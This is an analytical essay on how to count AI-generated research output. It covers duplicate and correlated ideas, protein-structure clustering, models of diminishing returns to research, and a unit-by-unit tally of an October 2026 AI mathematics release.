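| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

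The last row may be realistic for some machine output. Castellacci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and others that found error correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics between leading models from four companies. Song's team attributed this to shared training text, not to the models' design. If the same correlation held for research estimates, averaging all four models' answers would be worth about 1.2 independent answers.

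Errors that are the same in every study never average out. Bao and colleagues simulated a scientific field in which using more AI lets researchers run more studies but also makes the studies' errors more alike. In a young field, the benefit of extra studies can outweigh the harm from more similar errors. In a mature field with plenty of studies, more of them add little, and shared error accounts for most of the error that remains. The simulation shows that this could happen but not how often it does, since Bao and colleagues chose how strongly AI affects the errors.

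The formula that gave 632 distinct ideas estimates how many different things a system has produced, while the one that gave 10 effective estimates helps people decide how far to trust an answer. If 1,000 independent teams measure the effect of one drug, they produce one distinct result supported by a lot of evidence. If a model proposes 1,000 different drugs because of one mistaken belief about a disease, the proposals are all distinct, but they may all fail for the same reason.

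### Ideas that are nearly the same

The count so far has treated two ideas as either the same or different, but most overlap is partial. Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure the diversity of a forest, since ten species of pine are less diverse than ten unrelated species of tree. In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed measures of diversity that take similarity into account. In one version, the effective number of items is 1 divided by the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, of pairs picked at random, where the same item can be picked twice. Two equally common ideas with a similarity of 0.5 have an average of 0.75, so they count as about 1.33 ideas.

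A thousand equally common ideas count as about 10 if each has a similarity of 0.1 to every other. The arithmetic is the same as for correlated estimates, where the 0.1 would instead describe how often the estimates are wrong together.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured similarity in 219,655 machine-written ideas from 155 research areas. They gave an AI agent five related papers at a time and asked for a novel idea. They tested five agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's work, with five language models. In the simplest framework, the model answered once. The others could search earlier literature and revised their ideas through methods such as tournaments. In one framework, the model was told to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before".

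Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the vectors of ideas in the same area. The AI ideas had a breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for the human papers that the agents started from. The AI ideas were narrower in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. Mixing systems added only a little breadth, since ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart on average and ideas from different models were 0.570 apart. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies, so using models from several companies may not add much variety.

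The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five papers the agents had read. Their average distance from the papers' centre was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas included a research question absent from the five papers, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method. The comparison with later papers puts the AI ideas at a disadvantage, because a person may cite a paper for a minor point in work on another subject. Four of the five models were also fairly small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the lowest breadth, so a stronger model does not necessarily produce more varied ideas.

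The machines' breadth of 0.554 is 7.5 percent lower than the human breadth of 0.599, but the number of distinct ideas could differ by much more, or not at all. Suppose 1,000 human papers are all different and each is 0.599 from every other. If a machine copied 13 of them about 77 times each, the average distance between its 1,000 papers would be about 0.554. The average would be the same if it wrote 1,000 different papers, each 0.554 from every other.

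The similarity-weighted formula doesn't solve this problem. Applied to Tang and Yang's averages, it gives about 2.2 effective ideas per research area for the machines and 2.5 for people, however many ideas each area contains. These numbers are far too low because even texts about different problems in the same area get vectors that point in fairly similar directions. To use the formula, an analyst would first have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as overlapping at all.

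### More papers on a narrower range

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) looks for narrowing in published research. This study, which Castellacci and colleagues cite, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 of the papers as using AI, mostly older methods such as image classifiers. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not.

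Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by converting papers into vectors, drawing random batches of AI and non-AI papers, and measuring the diameter of the space each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. This is a reduction in diameter, not a count of topics, although they describe it as a 4.63 percent reduction in the volume of topics. Shrinking the diameter by 4.63 percent reduces a circle's area by 9 percent and a ten-dimensional ball's volume by 38 percent. The vectors have 768 dimensions, although the papers probably vary along far fewer.

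Multiplying the two results also wouldn't show that AI users cover 2.9 times as many topics, because the diameter describes a batch of papers by many authors and stays the same if someone adds a thousand near-copies in the middle. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They found that AI papers cluster in areas with plenty of data. Those areas might have attracted many researchers anyway.

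Hao and colleagues found more direct signs of duplication in how papers cite each other. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Across all fields, pairs that did not cite each other were usually further apart in subject than pairs that did, but the closest pairs without a citation were much closer than the closest pairs with one. Some teams may therefore have done nearly the same work without knowing it. Part of the difference between the closest pairs could be due to chance, since the sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and a larger group usually contains more extreme cases.

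### From 215 million proteins to 2 million

Protein structures show how much a count depends on the definition of a duplicate. AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million predicted structures. *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe* (Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers grouped them. They first grouped proteins whose chains of amino acids were at least half identical. They then took one structure from each group and grouped those with similar shapes. Finally, they removed incomplete proteins and set aside structures that resembled no other.

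| What counts as one item | Number |
|---|---|
| Every predicted structure | 214.7 million |
| Every group with similar sequences | 52.3 million |
| Every group with similar shapes | 18.7 million |
| The same, without incomplete proteins | 15.3 million |
| Only groups of two or more | 2.30 million |
| Only those unlike any structure known from experiments | 1.17 million |
| Only those that also match no known protein family | 0.71 million |

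The highest count is about 300 times the lowest. The drop from 15.3 million to 2.30 million comes from leaving out 13 million structures that had no match, not from removing duplicates. Some of these structures may be the most novel in the database, but many are probably wrong. Their average AlphaFold confidence score was 59 out of 100, compared with 72 for the rest.

A loose threshold puts different things in the same group, while a strict one splits up things that belong together. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues checked whether all the proteins in a group belonged to the same known families. As the similarity within groups rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of groups that passed this check rose from 29 to 94 percent. A stricter threshold would therefore have produced more uniform groups, but more of them.

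The count also depends on which item is counted. In *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains*, Lau, Bordin and colleagues (2024) divided the same database into domains, the parts of a protein that fold independently. They found nearly 365 million domains, more than the number of proteins, but 80 percent resembled families biologists already knew. According to *CATH v4.4*, an update to a catalogue of domains, 13,860 groups of these domains matched no known fold. These groups remain hypothetical until experiments confirm them.

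Adding a second system increased the number of structures more than the number of groups. *Metagenomic-scale analysis of the predicted protein structure universe* combines AlphaFold's database with more than 600 million predictions by another program, ESMFold, for proteins from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. The combined 820 million structures are nearly four times AlphaFold's total, but they form 5.12 million groups of two or more, only 2.2 times as many as AlphaFold's. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reports that the biomedical institute Biohub released an atlas of 1.1 billion predictions in May 2026. That figure alone does not show how many new kinds of structure the atlas contains.

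The right threshold depends on the user. A biologist who studies evolution may need only one structure from each group. A chemist designing a drug against a particular bacterium needs the exact shape of that bacterium's protein, and a similar protein from another species may not be close enough. An analyst can report the count at several thresholds, as in the table, or choose a single threshold before seeing the results.

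### People repeat each other too

People also duplicate each other's work, though not often by a strict definition. Clancy reviews the evidence in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that someone had published their result first at least once in their career. Clancy puts the chance of this happening to a single project at about 2.5 percent. Researchers who study protein structures report nearly all their results to one database, which makes duplicates easy to find. More than one team had worked on 2.9 percent of the proteins there. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of US patents.

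These rates probably understate how often people would have the same idea, because researchers check the literature and drop projects that others have finished. When a machine answers the same request a thousand times in parallel, it generates each answer without access to the others.

The human rates are also not comparable with the 95 percent duplicate rate in Si and colleagues' study. That study used a similarity threshold, while the academics in the survey counted only results that someone else had published first. Many human papers in a narrow field would probably count as duplicates under that threshold too. A fair comparison would apply the same test to human and machine output, as Tang and Yang did with distance.

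People duplicate important work more often than other work. The busiest group of similar proteins in the database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy calculates that if the chance that someone makes a given discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will make it within 20 years. At 10 percent a year, which he suggests might apply to important discoveries, the chance that nobody will make it falls to 12 percent.

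### What repetition is good for

The sociologist Robert Merton argued that such duplication is often useful. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he calls multiple discoveries "redundant, but not necessarily superfluous". Other scientists may overlook a discovery the first time, and they are more likely to notice it if someone makes it again. A second discovery also helps confirm the first, although people have sometimes made the same mistake independently.

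Duplicated effort also makes it more likely that someone solves a hard problem. If ten teams work independently and each has a 20 percent chance of success, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Ten more teams raise this to 99 percent, and after that another team is hardly worth paying for. Merton thought each kind of problem had an optimum amount of duplication, but he did not know how to calculate it.

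The same reasoning applies to machines only if their attempts are independent enough. Ten runs of one model, for example, may all fail at the same step. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help with replication and produce solid answers to specific questions, but they worry that it keeps scientists from pursuing new questions.

A discount for repetition should apply to counts of distinct ideas, but not automatically to counts of evidence. A careful replication adds no distinct result, but it can add almost a full unit of evidence if its errors are independent of the original's.

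### Discounting both sides of the ratio

Readers also see the same idea more than once. Suppose machines produce 1,000 papers, each containing one of 100 equally likely ideas, and people read 100 of the papers at random. Counted in papers, the gap ratio is 10. The 1,000 papers almost certainly contain all 100 ideas, so an analyst who removed duplicates only from the machines' output would get a ratio of 1 and wrongly conclude that people had kept up.

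But the 100 papers that people read contain only about 63 distinct ideas. With duplicates removed from both sides, the ratio is about 1.6, and people have missed about 37 ideas. If someone sorted the papers first and gave readers one on each idea, the same amount of reading would cover all 100 ideas.

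## Diminishing returns to more research

Counting only distinct results doesn't measure how much each one adds. Research has diminishing returns when each further unit of effort or output adds less than the one before. Repetition is one cause, but returns could diminish even without it, because researchers may solve the easy problems first. If a thousand times as many papers contain only thirty times as many important results, a gap ratio measured in papers will grow much faster than one measured in important results. Scholars have proposed several curves for this relationship.

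### Price's doubling times

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, estimated in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the number of scientists and publications doubled every 10 to 15 years, depending on how selectively he counted.

| What Price counted | Doubling time | Growth over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| Work that meets a stricter definition of science | 15 years | about 100-fold |
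| Work of very high quality | about 20 years | 32-fold |

Since 1,024 is 32 squared, the best work in the table grows as the square root of the total. Under this square-root rule, when the volume of research rises N-fold, the number of important results rises √N-fold. Price applied the same idea to people. He thought the number of scientists grew roughly as the square of the number of good ones, so a country that wanted five times as many good scientists would need about 25 times as many scientists in total. One explanation is that the most gifted people would have gone into science anyway, so expansion mostly brings in less gifted people.

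The evidence for the exponent of one half is thin. Lists of important discoveries depend on later judgement, so a list made in 1963 would have missed recent work whose value people had not yet recognised, making growth look slower than it was. Price also proposed a related rule, that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors, or ten authors out of 100. Later studies of publication records mostly found that output was less concentrated than this. Because they tested only how papers are distributed among authors, they do not refute the rule about how many results are important.

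The doubling times also show that two quantities grew over the same period, but not that growth in one caused growth in the other. If paper mills multiplied the number of papers by 100, we should not expect ten times as many important results.

### Rescher's logarithm

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a much larger discount. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, his law holds that knowledge is the logarithm of the available information. In base 10, knowledge increases by one unit when information grows from 1,000 items to 10,000, and the next unit takes another 90,000 items. When information grows exponentially, knowledge grows by only a fixed amount each year.

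In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher first distinguishes information from knowledge. Information needs to be little more than true, and the length of a text roughly measures it. Knowledge must also be informative and fit into an organised whole. He then borrows the physicist Pierre Duhem's idea that more detailed claims are less secure. We can be completely sure that a tree is between an inch and 100 yards tall, but less sure that it is 25 feet tall, give or take five. If security multiplied by detail can never exceed a constant c, the greatest possible security at a level of detail x is c/x. The area under that curve grows as the logarithm of x, and Rescher uses that area to measure the amount of high-quality information.

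This argument is a weak basis for the law because its x is the detail of a claim, not the number of papers or pages. Research can also raise the constant, since measuring the tree makes an estimate both more precise and more certain.

Rescher's view of knowledge as a hierarchy, like a treatise with chapters, sections and paragraphs, suggests a better argument. If each heading covers ten smaller ones, 1,000 items need three levels and a million need six, so the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Knowledge follows the same curve if every level has the same total value, which makes each item worth a tenth as much as the heading above it. This may describe a textbook quite well, but it fails when a detail at the lowest level turns out to be very valuable, such as a cure for a disease.

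The production-progress paradox from the discussion of papers fits the logarithm fairly well. A logarithm predicts steady progress under exponential growth, whereas the square-root rule predicts that a 500-fold rise in yearly papers would bring a 22-fold rise in progress. But Price's count of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, which is too fast for a logarithm. Rescher answered that both curves hold, at different levels of quality. The number of results at each level grows as the total raised to some power, with a smaller power for higher levels, and only first-rate results follow the logarithm. With a separate curve for each level, though, almost any data will fit one of them unless somebody defines the levels in advance.

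### Many problems of unequal difficulty

Another route to the logarithm starts from the difficulty of problems. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a single problem, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor, when nobody knows even roughly how much work it will take. Suppose that the answer lies somewhere between x and y units of work, and that each doubling within this range is equally likely to be the one that brings success. Then

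chance of success after z units of work = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If a problem could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold increase in effort is equally likely to bring the solution, the chance of solving it is 25 percent within 10 researcher-years, 50 percent within 100 and 75 percent within 1,000.

The formula assumes that people don't know how much work the problem needs, so it does not apply when they know more. For example, if every solution requires 1,000 units of routine work, the first 999 units have no chance of solving the problem. The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution. It describes only what people should expect beforehand, because they will either solve the problem or not.

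Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that a whole field can follow the curve in fact as well as in expectation. Suppose a field has ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved 10 problems after 10 researcher-years, 20 after 110, 30 after 1,110 and 40 after 11,110. Each batch of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before.

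Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no discovery dwarfs all the others. Diminishing returns depend heavily on the second assumption. If a problem that takes ten times as long were worth ten times as much, each batch in the example would yield the same value per unit of effort, and returns would not diminish.

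The order in which researchers tackle the problems matters less. Returns are also roughly logarithmic if researchers choose problems by the best ratio of benefit to effort, or if they work on every problem at once, although in the second case returns fall a little more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet examples, there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. When total effort doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the return on extra work falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas under a logarithm it would halve. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9. The fall is smaller with 100 problems because the list starts to run out, which concentrates effort on the few problems left. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it settles. That is probably right, but it is also a reason to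 doubt the logarithm, because if the new questions include easy and valuable ones, they replenish the supply of easy results.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws its evidence from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Approvals per year stayed roughly constant while spending grew exponentially, as a logarithm predicts, although regulators also raised their standards over the period. Experience curves fit less neatly. They show costs falling by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, which is logarithmic only if a fall from $100 to $80 counts as much as one from $10 to $8.

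### The economists' equation

Economists who study growth write the production of new ideas as

dA/dt = δL^λA^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, so dA/dt is the number of new ideas per year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the general level of productivity.

The exponent λ describes how the number of new ideas changes as more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice as many, because several teams chase the same result or wait for the same telescope. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers produce only ten times as many ideas.

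The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help on balance, as calculus helped physicists, and negative if they mainly leave fewer easy discoveries to make. At zero, the two effects cancel out.

Paul Romer's 1990 model in effect set both exponents to 1, so a constant number of researchers would make the economy grow by a constant percentage every year. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American researchers had risen about fivefold since 1950 without a matching rise in growth, and concluded that φ must be below 1. In that case, the growth rate of ideas eventually settles at λn ÷ (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ at 1, φ at −2 and 4 percent more researchers every year, ideas grow by about 1.3 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of ideas gradually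 falls towards zero.

With the same values, the stock of ideas grows as the cube root of the total amount of research ever done, so 1,000 times as much research gives ten times as many ideas.

A count of machine researcher-years gives the same total for a thousand copies of a model that all start today as for one copy that runs a thousand times faster. Both would face the penalty in φ, but the single copy would avoid the penalty in λ because it could use each result before choosing the next problem.

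### Four units of progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested whether a constant amount of research still produces a constant growth rate. They mostly measured research effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They repeated the test with several units of progress because no single unit captures all of it.

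| Unit of progress | What Bloom and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Doublings of the number of transistors on a chip | Each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s |
| US corn yields | Yields kept growing at a broadly similar rate while research rose at least fivefold |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per 100,000 people | Each published clinical trial saved more than eight years in 1985 and about one in 2006 |
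| Productivity of the US economy | Growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s |

In the cancer example, published trials are the input and years of life are the output, whereas a university ranking counts the same papers as knowledge output.

Each unit has its own weakness. For example, the economy's measured productivity also depends on regulation, education and errors in the statistics, and people survive longer after a cancer diagnosis partly because doctors find the disease earlier. But such different measures are unlikely to all show the same trend by chance, so together they are good evidence that constant percentage growth takes more and more research.

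Whether ideas have become harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. A chip had a few thousand transistors in 1971 and billions by 2014. Researchers have become about 18 times less productive if an idea is whatever doubles that number, but vastly more productive if an idea is whatever adds a thousand transistors. Bloom and colleagues measured progress in percentages because they were testing theories, such as Romer's, in which steady research brings steady percentage growth. Someone who wants to know how many more calculations a chip can do has no reason to do the same.

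The effect varies in both size and direction. With λ set to 1, the estimates imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2.1 for the whole economy. A φ estimated for one field is therefore a poor guide to φ in another.

### The best of many attempts

Sometimes only the best result matters. A chemical company that tests 1,000 catalysts will use one of them, so the other 999 are worth little once the tests are over. Samuel Kortum's 1997 model of economic growth treats each research project this way, as a random draw whose result people adopt only if it beats the best so far.

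How fast the best result improves depends on how rare great results are. Suppose the chance that an attempt exceeds a quality of x is e^(−x), so that each further step up in quality is rarer by the same factor. The best of N attempts will be near the level that one attempt in N exceeds. Setting e^(−x) equal to 1/N gives

best result ≈ ln N

The best of 1,000 attempts is then about 6.9, and the best of a million is about 13.8, only twice as good.

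Now suppose that quality follows a power law, so that the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α). Great results are still rare, but far less so. The same reasoning gives

best result ≈ N^(1/α)

With α at 2, the best of 1,000 attempts is about 32 and the best of a million is about 1,000. With α at 3, the figures are 10 and 100.

The logarithm and the square root are therefore both special cases. Which one applies depends on the very best results, and those are the results we have the least data on. For example, a record of 1,000 past attempts isn't enough to estimate how good a one-in-a-million attempt would be.

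Kortum needed a power law to explain how exponentially growing research could produce steady exponential growth. Jones showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that the first distribution, which has a thinner tail, is enough if researchers combine existing ideas. Under that distribution, the quality of the best combination grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations. N ingredients have 2^N possible combinations, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the quality of the best combination does too. But three hundred ingredients have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so both people and machines would need shortcuts to search them.

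Someone must also recognise the best result. If a check wrongly passes one flawed attempt in 1,000, about 1,000 of a million flawed attempts will pass. The formulas also suit problems where one answer replaces another. Proofs of different Erdős problems each keep their value, so for a collection of separate problems, the total value of the results matters as well as the best result.

### A thousandfold rise in three years

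Suppose that machine output grows tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold in three years, while human capacity to absorb it grows by 4 percent a year. The machine rate resembles a scenario in Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*. As 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes it, the scenario starts with 1,000 running copies of an AI and multiplies them by ten every year, reaching 100 million after five years. The tenfold rate is an assumption about the number of copies, not a measurement of their output, which would grow more slowly than the number of copies if λ is below 1.

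If machines start by issuing 10,000 items a year and people start by absorbing 1,000, the gap ratio in plain items is 10. After three years, machines issue 10 million items a year and people absorb about 1,125.

| Value grows as | Machine side rises | Human side rises | Gap ratio at the start | Gap ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of items | 1,000-fold | 1.12-fold | 10 | about 8,900 |
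| The square root of the number | 32-fold | 1.06-fold | 3.2 | 94 |
| The logarithm of the number | 1.75-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The machine side rises 1.75-fold in the last row because the base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 10 million is 7. The increase depends on the starting point: the same thousandfold growth would raise the logarithm 2.5-fold from 100 items (from 2 to 5), but only 1.4-fold from 10 million (from 7 to 10). The square root would rise about 32-fold from any starting point.

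The logarithm also depends on the unit of volume. If each item contains 5,000 words and we count words instead of items, machine output goes from 50 million to 50 billion, and its logarithm rises 1.39-fold instead of 1.75-fold, although the research is the same. A ratio of logarithms is therefore not a sound gap ratio. Like the Fahrenheit scale, the logarithm has an arbitrary zero, which falls wherever the count equals one. The difference between two logarithms is still meaningful, so an analyst can say that machines gained three tenfold steps while people gained a twentieth of a step.

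Both sides of a ratio need the same treatment. Taking the square root of only the machine side would make the starting ratio 100 to 1,000, and people would seem to comprehend ten times as much as machines produce. But the right treatment of the human side is not obvious, because under the square-root rule only 100 of the 10,000 machine items are important, and the number of these that people absorb depends on how they choose what to read.

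| How people choose their 1,000 items | Important items absorbed at the start | Gap ratio at the start | Gap ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 10 | about 8,900 |
| So that the square-root rule holds for what they read | 32 | 3.2 | 94 |
| Perfectly, important items first | 100 | 1 | 2.8 |

If people read at random, the discount doesn't change the ratio, because they read the same share of important items as of other items. If they could pick out the important items perfectly, they could keep up at first. But three years later there are about 3,160 important items, and people can read only 1,125 items of any kind, so they would still fall behind. These figures ignore the extra time that important results usually take to understand.

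### AI-written code at Google DeepMind

AI research is a useful place to look for diminishing returns because machines already do a large share of the work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes that relied heavily on AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but around 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

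A count of machine-written code would therefore have shown a large rise in output over those months without a matching rise in progress. Part of the reason may be that code is only part of the work. If writing code takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 80 percent as long as before. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves programs, provides a smaller example. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, recalls that in 2025 AlphaEvolve sped up a key part of Gemini's software by 23 percent, which shortened training by about 1 percent. That part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

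In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. The News International reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal points out that this wording was the Financial Times's summary, not a direct quotation, and that the interview gave no figure for how much AI helped. The laboratory released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants that balance speed and depth differently, so four releases do not amount to four times the usual progress.

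Both accounts may be right. AI's contribution could have grown since the data for the October report were collected, or AI may have helped a great deal by keeping progress from slowing. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep doubling transistor counts at the old rate, so a steady pace in AI may likewise require much more effort, with machines supplying part of it. Telling these explanations apart requires an estimate of how fast the laboratory would have progressed without AI.

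Recursive self-improvement also changes the economists' equation, because the number of effective researchers, L, then rises with the stock of ideas, A. Suppose each 1 percent increase in A raises L by k percent. Growth speeds up over time if λk is greater than 1 − φ, but not otherwise. With λ at 1, k would have to exceed about 3.1 if AI research resembled the whole economy, but only about 0.2 if it resembled chip design. A few months of steady progress is too little evidence to tell which of the two AI research resembles.

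### When the attempts get better

All these curves describe what happens when people add more research. The main objection to applying them to machines is that new models also change the quality of each attempt. In the example with ln N, doubling the typical quality of an attempt doubles the best result. Achieving this with more attempts would require squaring their number, so 10,000 attempts by the better model would match 100 million by the old one. Under a power law with α = 2, the same improvement in quality is worth only four times as many attempts. Better models therefore matter most where the returns to more attempts diminish fastest.

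Mathematics in 2026 supports the objection. A curve fitted to the Erdős problems that AI had solved by February would have predicted further minor results, but by November AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

If a new model makes every problem in Cotton-Barratt's field ten times easier, the effect is the same as doing ten times as much work, and the field moves one step along the same logarithmic curve. The curve changes shape only if the model helps more with some problems than with others. For example, a model that cut the hardest problems from 1,000 researcher-years to 20 and left the easy ones unchanged would make many problems solvable at almost the same time.

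The historical curves show diminishing returns even though research tools improved over the century they cover. Chip designers in 2014 had powerful design software and far better microscopes than their predecessors in 1971, yet each doubling of chip density took 18 times as many of them. But those tools helped researchers whose own abilities and number changed slowly, while a new AI model can improve every machine researcher at once. The past data contain no comparable case, so a thousandfold rise in machine output could yield far more than 32 times as many important results, or far fewer if most of the extra output is routine.

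## The October 2026 mathematics release counted in each unit

OpenAI and outside analysts have used several units to count the mathematics that the company released on 6 October 2026, which makes the release a good test of how much the choice of unit matters. The results came from the unreleased model that had produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and put 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, in a public online repository.

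Each family adds one to the count, though the results vary greatly in importance. One family proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. Another shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. A third is about Snaky, a six-square shape that a player tries to complete in a game related to noughts and crosses.

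### One prompt per problem

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The Navier–Stokes proof had taken 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to a passage from the magazine quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Constantin reports two exceptions to the standard procedure in October: a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

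*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts the average result's three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. OpenAI said in August that the tokens needed to solve ten earlier problems would cost roughly $2,000, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per problem, which falls within the same dollar range.

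These figures appear to leave out the failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, the total would be between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. The real figure could be lower if the model stopped early on problems it couldn't solve, or higher if it ran until it reached a limit.

The model produced a publishable result for about 9 percent of the problems and a complete solution for about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent. In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (writing as Persiflage, 2026) repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results in August, which would be a rate of 2 percent. These rates can't show how fast the models are improving, because the problems were different each time and the August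 figure is hearsay.

### From 722 papers to three

| What is counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 722 | Released on 6 October |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | One family each |
| Computing cost of those results | $37,000–$372,000 | $100–$1,000 each, without failures |
| Problems solved completely | about 234 | 63 percent of 372 |
| Problems solved in special cases | about 100 | 27 percent of 372 |
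| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42 percent of 372, by 10 October |
| Problems on a list of 500 leading ones | 90 | AI systems compiled the list |
| Results of the highest theoretical importance | at least 3 | Judgement of Leech and colleagues |
| Results that people understand | unknown | |
| Distinct new methods | unknown | |

The largest count of output is about 240 times the smallest. Leech and colleagues published the percentages four days after the release.

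Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three for errors within 24 hours, which leaves 719 if it has withdrawn no others. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 cases include only errors that people noticed and OpenAI acted on within four days. The OSVerify agents later found mistakes in all 11 preprints that Liu lists.

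OpenAI said it would add Lean proofs to the repository as it obtained them, so 156 is a minimum. On 23 November it also added a new paper on a famous problem in computing. The highest catalogue number, which is at least 376, may overstate the number of families because some numbers, such as 123, seem to be unused.

The 156 results with complete Lean proofs count as proved, although Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other 216 may well be correct too, but they need slower checking.

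### Several papers for one problem

Counting families instead of papers cuts the total roughly in half, but the effect varies by field. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science (1.8 per family) and 50 papers in 37 families for combinatorics (1.4 per family). Counting papers would therefore make the model look stronger in theoretical computer science, relative to combinatorics, than counting families would.

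The papers in a family prove different results. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can, meaning that no fast method exists unless P equals NP. One paper proves the conjecture, and others in the family prove limits on how well a fast algorithm can approximate particular problems, such as splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide.

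Theorists already knew that most of these limits would follow from the conjecture, so the extra papers add few new facts. They do provide independent evidence for the limits, because their proofs do not rely on the proof of the conjecture and would still hold if that proof were wrong. This evidence is less valuable now that the family has a formal version in Lean, although a direct argument for one limit may still be easier to understand than the general proof.

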